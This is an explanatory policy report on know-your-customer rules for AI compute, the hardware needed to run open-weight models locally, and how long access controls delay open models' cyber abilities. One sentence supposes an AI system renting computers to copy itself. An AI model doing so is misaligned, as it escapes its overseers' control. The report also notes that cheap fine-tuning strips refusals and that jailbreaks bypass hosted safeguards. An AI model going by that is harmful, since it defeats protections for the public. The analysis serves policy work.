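The Senate had not passed the Remote Access Security Act by mid-November. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill. The Act was not among them and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

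Some KYC conditions are already in force, but they apply to exported chips. Since 15 January 2026, Commerce has considered licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under a rule in the Federal Register (2026). The seller must describe how the Chinese buyer will check its own customers, so that military users and other prohibited parties cannot use the chips remotely. The seller must also list any remote users from seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs Commerce's approval to share weights trained on them with anyone not named in the application. These conditions cover inference as well as training. They may matter little in practice, because Nvidia has since said it no longer sells licensed H200s to China.

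Another rule took effect on 19 November, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). It requires licences for some shipments to overseas data centers that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in countries such as China. A data center may also need a licence to start serving such a company with chips it already has. Operators would struggle to comply without knowing where their customers are based, so the rule in effect requires KYC checks on the largest customers.

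### What a cloud company would notice

A check at the start can reveal that a customer is on a sanctions list or is using a shell company to hide the real owner. Monitoring during the rental can reveal that the customer is not using the chips as declared, since training and inference tend to use different arrangements of chips and networks. The records can also help the police after a crime, which is one of the stated purposes of the Commerce proposal. Egan and Heim add the case of an AI system that tries to rent computers for itself, for example to make copies of itself. A provider that serves only verified legal entities should turn it away.

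The provider does not normally see the customer's requests, and some providers offer "confidential computing", which uses technical safeguards to prevent them from seeing any of the customer's data.

An example shows how far apart the largest and smallest uses are. It assumes that checks start at 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's revoked order. It also assumes that each chip does 10^15 operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H200, and rents for an illustrative $2 an hour. The provider counts every rented hour as if the chip ran at full speed, which overstates the customer's actual computing.

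The small customer has downloaded an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters and wants to fine-tune it on 100 million tokens of text. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, so the job needs

6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 1.8 × 10^19 operations.

One chip at full speed would finish in five hours. Real chips run well below full speed and people make mistakes, so the table allows four chips for a whole day. The table's last column shows the same customer running the finished model on four chips continuously for a year.

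| | Training run at the threshold | Fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model | Running the model for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips rented | 10,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Time | 116 days | 1 day | 365 days |
| Operations the provider counts | 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Share of the threshold | 100% | 0.00035% | 0.13% |
| Rent | About $56 million | About $190 | About $70,000 |

At this rate, the customer would need almost 400 years to set off the first warning, at 50% of the threshold. With the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, it would still take about 40 years. Yet a day of fine-tuning, which costs less than many people's monthly phone bill, can be enough to remove a model's trained refusals.

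The Commerce proposal could cover this customer's fine-tuning, because it defines training as any process by which a model learns from data, and a model with "at least tens of billions of parameters" can count as one of concern. But a provider has to report only the deals it knows about, and it would learn almost nothing about the model from renting out four chips for a day. Running the finished model isn't training, so the provider would not have to report it. A foreign customer would still have to give a name and a payment method, which investigators could use later. An American customer would be exempt once the provider had confirmed their nationality.

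### Small providers, foreign hosts and owned machines

A customer who needs 10,000 connected chips has very few suppliers to choose from. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a small number of American providers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle, which have the staff to carry it out. Someone who needs four chips can go to any small company that owns a few servers. The Commerce proposal covers these companies too, and lets them adapt their checks to their size. It also lets resellers adopt the checks of the provider whose services they sell, which would lower the cost. But Commerce would have to supervise many small firms, and a customer trying to avoid scrutiny needs to find only one with careless checks.

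The Commerce proposal covers American companies, including their foreign branches, and foreign resellers of American services, but not foreign companies that rent out their own servers abroad. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that the US government has alleged that Moonshot AI used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centers. The article also cites JPMorgan's view that enforcing the Remote Access Security Act could mean making Asian cloud companies verify customers and obtain licences.

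In November, Nvidia told buyers on its own initiative that it would no longer sell AI chips to companies that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese firms. A chip maker has leverage over a foreign host that wants more chips, but much less over one that already has enough or can buy Huawei chips.

Banks have an international body to close such gaps. The Financial Action Task Force, founded by the G7 countries in 1989, sets common standards and publishes a list of countries that fail to meet them. Egan and Heim wanted a similar organisation for AI computing.

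Cloud companies can't run know-your-customer checks on people who use their own hardware, because there is no customer account to check. The 2023 scheme could extend to companies that train very large models in their own data centers, though according to the proposal this would probably need a new executive order. The proposal does not suggest extending the scheme to organizations with only a few servers.

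### The Bank Secrecy Act as a warning

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued that the banking model had failed and that AI policy should not copy it. It calculated that in a single year the Bank Secrecy Act cost $59 billion in compliance and produced 28 million reports on customers, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, or about one for every 100,000 reports.

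The figures come from Cato's own analyst, Nick Anthony. The cost is plausible. A survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, put US spending on financial-crime compliance at $40.7 billion in 2022, although the two totals may not cover the same things. The number of investigations is a poor guide to the law's value, because the IRS is only one of the agencies that use the reports and because the number leaves out criminals who kept their money out of banks for fear of being reported.

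Congress's complaints about reports on large cash transactions are better evidence. In 1994 it told the Treasury to cut the number of these reports by at least 30%. In 2001 it found that their volume was again getting in the way of law enforcement, and in 2020 it ordered the Treasury to reconsider the $10,000 reporting threshold.

Cato's main example is an AI company that must monitor business customers who use its models for cybersecurity. Because a defender and a criminal can type the same request, the company would have to rely on what customers say about themselves, and criminals would lie. AI companies afraid of penalties would report every borderline case, and the monitoring logs would discourage legitimate research and attract thieves.

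These objections apply strongly to any duty to judge what customers intend, but much less to a threshold based on total operations, which a provider can calculate from its bills. Such a threshold would also affect far fewer customers than cash reporting does, since millions of ordinary people and businesses handle more than $10,000 in cash but very few customers spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. The Commerce proposal falls between an intent duty and a compute threshold. It would impose costs on every provider with foreign customers, but most of the records would stay with the providers instead of being reported to the government.

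Cato also argues that people will evade AI checks more easily than banking rules, by spreading tasks across accounts or running open-weight models on their own hardware. This is right for a customer with four chips, who will never reach the threshold anyway. Splitting up a frontier training run is much harder, because developers want thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them. Dividing the run between five cloud companies would lose those connections.

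Cato accepts one use of KYC, for the small groups of partners who get early access to an AI company's most capable systems. OpenAI's Daybreak Red works roughly this way.

### The case for checking very large users

A defender of the 2023 scheme can accept almost all of this, because the scheme was never meant to cover people who fine-tune small models. Egan and Heim expected most customers to fall far below the threshold and a few well above it, with hardly any in between. If that is right, the government can monitor the large customers without burdening the others, and splitting up purchases to stay under the threshold is unattractive because a customer would have to hide almost the whole project. This was an expectation rather than a measurement, and more customers may fall in between now.

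Checks on large training runs also affect models that people later run at home, because training the most capable open-weight models still takes a great deal of computing. If the allegation against Moonshot is true, a check by the Asian data centers might have alerted the US government before the company had any weights to publish. One check at that stage could do more than thousands of checks on people who later run copies. Training checks don't affect weights that are already public, and a developer with enough chips of its own can avoid them.

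The threshold also has to keep up with better training methods. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue that more efficient training will soon make any fixed threshold out of date. They propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do. The panel could lower the threshold when a new model matches an older one's performance with less computation.

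Each reduction in the threshold would cover more ordinary businesses. With the chips and prices in the example, a threshold of 10^24 operations would cover anyone who rented 1,000 chips for 12 days, which would cost about $560,000. The customer who ran a 30-billion-parameter model on four chips all year would have used only 13% of that number of operations.

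## What it takes to run a capable model on your own hardware

A customer who rents four chips to run a 30-billion-parameter model could instead buy a machine to run it. Two short calculations, one for memory and one for speed, give a good idea of which models a machine can run.

### Memory and speed

A computer running a model needs enough memory for all of its weights and for the text it is working on:

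memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 GB at 4 bits.

Working memory grows with the length of the text, because the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read. A conventional design with 64 layers, each storing two sets of 1,024 two-byte numbers per token, needs about a quarter of a megabyte per token. A context of 32,000 tokens, or about 80 pages, then takes 8.4 GB. At 100,000 tokens it takes 26 GB, about twice as much as the 27-billion-parameter model's weights at 4 bits. Newer designs need less. In Moonshot's Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing record.

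To produce a token, the chip has to read weights from memory, and this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The maximum speed for one conversation is therefore

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

where bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can deliver each second. A server with many users can produce far more tokens in total, because it reads the weights once and applies them to several conversations.

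A "dense" model reads all of its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Mistral Large 4, has to keep all of its experts in memory but reads only a few of them at a time. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token and reads about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%. Such a model runs much faster than a dense model of the same size.

### Three models and the machines that run them

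The table applies both formulas to a model for a gaming card, one for a small private cluster and one for data-center servers. Chips that each hold some of a model's layers process each token in turn, so together they have the same speed limit as a single chip. Chips that work in parallel can exceed this limit, but they lose time exchanging data.

| | Qwen 3.6-27B | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
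| Parameters stored | 27 billion | 744 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used per token | 27 billion | 40 billion | 104 billion |
| Weights at 16 bits | 54 GB | 1,488 GB | About 5,600 GB |
| Weights at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 372 GB | About 1,400 GB |
| Example machine | One RTX 5090 gaming card | Eight RTX PRO 6000 workstation cards | Eight B300 data-center chips |
| Memory of that machine | 32 GB | 768 GB | 2,304 GB |
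| Bytes read per token at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 20 GB | 52 GB |
| Bandwidth of one chip | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |
| Speed limit, chips working in turn | 133 tokens/s | 90 tokens/s | 154 tokens/s |

Qwen 3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs on Nvidia's RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory. It generates at most about 69 tokens a second on that card, much faster than anyone reads. Osman (2026), who runs a company that helps customers run models locally, says in *The Desktop Frontier* that the newest 27-billion-parameter models surpass Llama 3 405B, a model 15 times as large, but he doesn't name a test.

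GLM-5.2 has about 700 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's staff ran it on their own servers after the July break-in. Osman says it runs on a server with eight workstation cards or on a DGX Station, Nvidia's most powerful under-desk computer. According to vLLM (2026), which makes a popular program for running models on servers, two GB300 data-center chips with 288 GB each can hold the 4-bit weights of DeepSeek's similarly sized models. A dense model as large as GLM-5.2 would read 372 GB per token and generate fewer than five tokens a second on the workstation cards. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the financial company Revolut has 2,000 engineers writing code with GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, on the company's own servers.

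Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published weights take up 1.56 TB. That is somewhat more than the formula gives, because Moonshot left parts of the model, such as the attention layers, at higher precision. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans, a company that hosts the model, notes that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has 1,536 GB of memory, too little to hold even the weights. Eight of the newer B300 chips can hold them, though vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says the model barely fits. On 16 GB300 chips, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for one user, and 370 with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass. The speed limit applies to each pass, so getting several tokens from one pass can exceed it.

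Serving many people takes more chips. NVIDIA describes a K3 set-up with 32 of its older H200 chips, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

A patient user could make do with much less. In *Deploy guide & hardware requirements for Kimi-K3*, a discussion on Hugging Face, one participant recommends 16 DGX Sparks, small Nvidia desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. Together they could hold the weights, but their memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s each would limit them to about five tokens a second for one user. Another post, *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, suggests an old two-processor AMD server with 16 channels of ordinary memory, helped by a graphics card. The server's memory alone would allow at most about eight tokens a second. These are proposals rather than measurements, but the arithmetic is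 sound. Five tokens a second would be painfully slow for programming, but it adds up to more than 400,000 tokens a day.

### Prices and the memory shortage

Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in January 2025. The RTX PRO 6000 sold for roughly $8,500 that year, so eight of them would have cost nearly $70,000, not including the server. In July, Raymond (2026) estimated in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?* that a machine with 12 to 16 H200 chips to run Kimi K3 would cost 100 to 200 million yen, or about $650,000 to $1.3 million at 155 yen to the dollar. He thought this was out of reach for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes. Sixteen DGX Sparks would have cost about $64,000 at their 2025 launch price.

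Buyers in late 2026 will probably pay more than the 2025 prices. Memory chips have been in short supply since late 2025, as manufacturers moved production to the fast memory that AI chips use. Models like K3 add to the demand, and *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) predicted that memory makers would gain whatever happened to the model. According to Osman, even the RTX 3090 was selling in mid-2026 for more than its original price of $1,499.

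The memory shortage especially affects local inference because the cheapest ways to run a large model require a lot of ordinary memory. It may delay a small company that wants to build its first private cluster. It limits people who already own a suitable card much less, because they can download better models as they are released.

### Better models on the same hardware

Developers have four main ways to get more ability out of a given amount of memory.

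In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student on the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished answers, but millions of these can still be useful training data. White House officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, and Moonshot had not publicly responded when K3's weights came out. API gatekeeping can make this kind of copying harder, but it can't undo it once the student's weights are public. The student usually loses some of the teacher's breadth because it has fewer weights to store rare facts.

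Better training data also helps. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on 18 trillion tokens, and that it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o with about a sixth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B. They warn that developers can raise scores on public tests by training on tasks that closely resemble the test questions, so a small model may do worse in real work than its scores suggest.

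A developer can also keep training a finished model without making it larger. GLM-5.3 has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai credits all the improvement to further training, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). By Z.ai's figures, the model improved by 50% on the company's programming test. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks, it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. A private cluster that ran GLM-5.2 in June can run the more capable GLM-5.3 on the same chips.

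Moonshot improved K3 in a similar way to make K3.1 Pro. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, its margin over the average model rose from 0.9% to 5.1%, according to IT之家. The gains from further training can be uneven, however. In the comparison in Osman's talk, Qwen 3.6-27B beats the older Qwen 3.5-397B on some programming tests, but the larger model still wins several tests of knowledge and reasoning.

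Z.ai's GLM-5.4, announced in November, runs 28 of its layers twice so that the second pass refines the results of the first. iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model, with 750 billion parameters, matches others with two to three trillion. By 23 November, Z.ai had published neither full test results nor the weights. The second pass needs no extra memory for the weights, but the machine has to read more bytes for each token. The model also tends to reason for too long. In one early test it took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Xataka.

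Quantization saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small groups, 32 weights each in K3, and gives each group its own scale. The rounding errors are usually hard to notice at 8 bits and small at 4, but quality tends to fall quickly below about 3 bits. Moonshot reduced the loss by simulating 4-bit rounding late in K3's training so the model could adapt. Because K3 already uses 4-bit weights, users can't shrink it another fourfold without a serious loss of quality.

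### Puri's study of small models and large-scale fraud

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined how quickly small models were improving and how much computing a criminal would need to use them. Puri, who works at the American policy research organisation RAND, took scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged six tests of reasoning, mathematics, scientific knowledge and following instructions. Among the models that had passed an average of 35% by a given date, the size that a quarter of them fell below shrank about tenfold in a year. The year probably ended in spring 2025, since Puri consulted his sources that May.

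Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to these tests. His measure would also fall if people uploaded many slightly changed copies of one good small model, even if nobody made a better one. But a *Nature Machine Intelligence* study of 51 open-weight models, which Osman cites, found a similar pace. The number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months, a roughly elevenfold drop in a year. The two studies share some tests, so they are only partly independent.

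Osman predicts that a 32 GB gaming card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. At 4 bits per parameter, such a card can hold about 50 billion parameters with some room left for context, so developers would have to match GLM-5.2 with about a fifteenth of its parameters. At the rate of improvement reported in the *Nature Machine Intelligence* study, that would take about 14 months. But that study tested models on exam questions and short programs, and the trend may not hold for the long programming tasks that make GLM-5.2 useful.

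Puri then estimated the computing needed for AI versions of four schemes. The first was a 2015 fraud in which criminals impersonated employees of the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, costing the company more than $46 million. For the AI version, he assumed that a model would write about ten emails to each of the company's 1,000 employees over two weeks or more. The second was a network of fake accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum. He assumed that a model would write 50,000 to 100,000 short posts for a similar campaign. The other two were making 75,000 to 150,000 fake nude images for extortion, and phone fraud in which a cloned voice has to answer within one or two seconds.

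He measured how much computing each kind of output took on an Nvidia V100, a data-center chip from 2017, and varied the assumptions at random. He then widened the estimates tenfold in both directions to allow for tasks and efficiencies he had left out. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could handle most of the resulting range. Ten V100s, which he says cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would be enough for even the highest estimate. The speed formula gives a similar answer. The Brexit campaign would need at most 10 million tokens, and a gaming card running a 27-billion-parameter model at 133 tokens a second could write them in 21 hours.

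Governments could try to lower their computing thresholds far enough to catch such schemes, but they would also catch some ordinary workloads. Puri estimated the computing needed for five such workloads and concluded that each takes more than any of the campaigns, though his figures support this for only some of them. At two operations per parameter per token, the Brexit campaign takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations. Training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19, and predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18. But transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call center takes at most 10^14. Puri's figure for screening a company's email is also far below the campaign's, partly because of a multiplication error. Correcting the error would bring the figure up to the campaign's lower estimate.

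Puri's policy conclusion still holds despite this, because a limit low enough to stop the Brexit campaign would also interfere with protein research and online advertising. Even the highest estimate of the campaign's computing is less than a millionth of a threshold of 10^24 operations. Puri accepts that computing limits help against threats that grow with scale, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance. Against other threats, he suggests testing what models can do, using AI for defense, marking AI-generated content and making institutions more resilient. He also describes the difficulties of each.

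The estimates assume that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters is good enough for these schemes. Puri says this is not fully proven, but he cites a study in which a 7-billion-parameter model was more persuasive on political questions than a human control group. His evidence on targeted scam emails comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model, but he argues that open-weight models of about 32 billion parameters or fewer have since overtaken it in a ranking by users. For writing emails and posts, the assumption looks safer at the end of 2026, given how much models of this size have improved.

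Computing was not the main obstacle in the historical cases, either. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign both took place before capable language models existed. Puri's simulation of the Ubiquiti fraud assumes that the criminals already control the email accounts they need. A model would save them labor, but they would still have to find victims and collect the money.

Puri did not simulate pathogen design or cyberattacks that depend on finding and exploiting new software flaws. Small models may be much less useful for these tasks because they contain less knowledge and make more mistakes in long tasks. GLM-5.3, which came close to the best closed models at finding vulnerabilities in Z.ai's tests, needs about 370 GB for its weights even at 4 bits, more than eleven times the memory of an RTX 5090.

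## How much time access controls buy

Access controls on an AI ability give defenders time until an open-weight model acquires it, because people who want to use it before then have to go through a company that can refuse them. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of August 2026, and since then anyone with suitable servers has been able to use its hacking skills without a company's permission. The amount of time depends partly on the hardware of the people the controls are meant to stop.

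For someone who owns or rents servers, the calculation is

time bought = date of the first open-weight match − date of the first closed model with the ability

Someone with a single gaming card usually waits longer, because the first match tends to be too big for it:

time bought = wait for an open-weight match + time until a matching model shrinks to fit the card

Suppose a closed model first becomes able to do a task in January, and an open-weight model that needs eight data-center chips can do it by May. An open-weight model that fits on a gaming graphics card can do it by March of the next year. Access controls would then have delayed a criminal group with servers by four months and a lone hobbyist by fourteen.

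How much time access controls buy depends on the ability. If Puri is right that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters can already write convincing scam emails, access controls no longer buy any time against email fraud, even if they still do against cyberattacks. Both formulas also assume that the hosted model's safeguards hold, but someone with a working jailbreak or a stolen API key does not have to wait for a capable local model.

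### Why the leader can stay ahead

Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year as chips improve and developers find better methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two results. More developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect), and every developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). This includes the developer with the most computing power, which tends to reach new abilities first.

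Suppose one lab trains its models with 10^26 operations and another with 10^25, and training becomes four times as efficient in a year. The smaller lab can then build a model that would have taken 4 × 10^25 operations a year earlier, which brings it much closer to the larger lab's old model. But the larger lab can build one that would have taken 4 × 10^26, so it is still ten times ahead. Access controls will soon be useless for the old model's abilities but have just started to matter for the new model's.

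The same reasoning gives a rough prediction of the lag:

lag = doubling time of effective computing × log2(computing gap)

Effective computing here means operations multiplied by efficiency. If it doubles every six months, a lab with a tenth of the leader's effective computing needs about 20 months, or 3.3 doublings, to reach the leader's current level.

A tenfold gap is realistic. According to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. Yet the lags that researchers have measured are far shorter than 20 months, so smaller labs must be catching up by other means. Epoch doubts that they invent better methods faster than the large labs, because testing new methods takes a lot of computing. Smaller labs can copy the leaders' methods,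 but the leaders can copy theirs too. Epoch gives the most weight to training on a stronger model's output, which it tentatively guesses makes a tenfold gap several times smaller.

### Measurements of the lag

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed and open-weight models over time using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Among models released since January 2023, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Epoch reports this as three months. The lag varied widely. The Chinese company DeepSeek took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was for a while level with the best closed model.

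In its 2026 update, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the closed frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and identified the latest date on which the closed frontier had not been significantly better than that model. This test is lenient, since an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it has at least a 5% chance of being better. Requiring it to have a higher score raises the lag to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, above OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November (153.5). By the stricter test, it was at least five months behind.

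The rise from three months to four is too small to show that the gap is widening, because four months lies within the earlier interval and Epoch changed its method. The distance in points has also barely moved, from about 7 to 8. Open-weight models keep passing scores that leading models reached earlier, while the leaders continue to improve, as Pilz, Heim and Brown would expect. Individual models can nearly catch up with much less computing. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with roughly a tenth of the training computation, although Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

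In August 2025, Epoch AI also estimated how long someone with one gaming card must wait for a model that matches the best available. It calculated that an RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each, and the older RTX 4090 about 27 billion. It fitted one trend line to the best models within these limits and another to the best models of any size. The small models trailed by 6.3 months on a general index, by a little over seven months on each of two difficult exams, and by 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. On one of the exams, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

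The lag is longest when measured by users' votes, which fits Epoch's warning that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests. Epoch also assumed a short context of 8,000 tokens. Reasoning models can produce 20,000 tokens for one answer, and the extra working memory would leave room on an RTX 5090 for a model with only about 25 billion parameters.

In Epoch's 2026 data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 in February 2026, against 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. By the stricter test, a model small enough for the card was at least ten months behind. This is only one model, and the uncertainty around its score spans ten points, but it doesn't suggest that the wait for gaming cards has fallen below Epoch's range of 6 to 12 months.

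### Cyber skills

General scores are weak evidence about a specific danger. AISI's figure of four to seven months on cyber tasks comes from two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

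The other kind of test is a simulated company network that the model has to take over without help. One such network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not at the frontier when it came out.

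AISI can't tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It has only a few such networks, so it treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so its tests may slightly understate their ability. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

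The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities resemble those of Opus 4.6 (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Overall, CAISI places the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

Some of CAISI's tests are secret, so its results can help show whether a model was tuned to public tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. The gap could be wider on PortBench because Z.ai trained its model on material resembling the public test, or because PortBench is harder and better separates the strongest models from the rest. In either case, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on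 PortBench than Opus 4.6, so four months understates its lag in at least some programming work.

The table collects the measurements.

| Measured by | What the open-weight models had to match | Period or model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, allowing for uncertainty | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, allowing for uncertainty | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
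| Epoch AI | General index, with a higher score | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Four general measures, on one gaming card | To August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | Cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | All tests | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

These lags start when a closed model is released, so they don't account for models that developers withhold. Epoch gives this omission, which became important in 2026, as one reason the true gap may be larger than its estimates.

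### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company worried mainly that the model could not only find flaws but also turn them into the building blocks of an attack and combine these into a complete one.

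Outside evaluators confirmed that the model was a real advance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Epoch AI concluded from a range of cyber tests that the model was a big jump in exploiting flaws. It also concluded that some older tests had hidden this jump because the best models were already scoring close to full marks. AISI cautioned in July that its newly published lag figures did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump.

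Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, less than five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Anthropic then tested it against Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 came without meaningful safeguards.

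Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which provides known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. In an internal Anthropic test, each model tried to seize control of 100 programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded with 4% and Mythos Preview with 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not succeeded at all, according to Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

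Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. It found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) notes that this took a day and less than an hour of a researcher's attention, and that Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This kind of test is more realistic than a benchmark, but without a matching session for Mythos Preview, it cannot show that the two models are equal.

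Vonk, who generally favours running models locally, points out that Anthropic profits from closed models and that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. CAISI, which sells no models, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best US models on a combined cyber measure. CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1% on ExploitBench, compared with 100% for the best US model. On ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, the scores were 9.4% and 44.4%.

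The two assessments are compatible. CAISI gives partial credit and takes the best of three attempts, while Anthropic counts complete exploits in every attempt. More importantly, Anthropic compares GLM-5.3 with a model from April, while CAISI compares it with the best model available in September. In July CAISI had given Mythos Preview 57.2% on ExploitBench, which is close to GLM-5.3's 61.1% if the scoring stayed the same.

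By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, released in June. In Z.ai's own six-hour test on ExploitGym, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130, according to eWeek. Over the same summer, the access effect made April's level of ability publicly downloadable, while the performance effect kept the closed models well ahead.

AISI's caution was therefore reasonable in July but soon out of date for building exploits. It is still unclear whether it is out of date for long attacks too. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the whole of The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. GLM-5.2 had stalled a third of the way through The Last Ones, and skill at exploiting a single program does not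 prove that GLM-5.3 could finish it.

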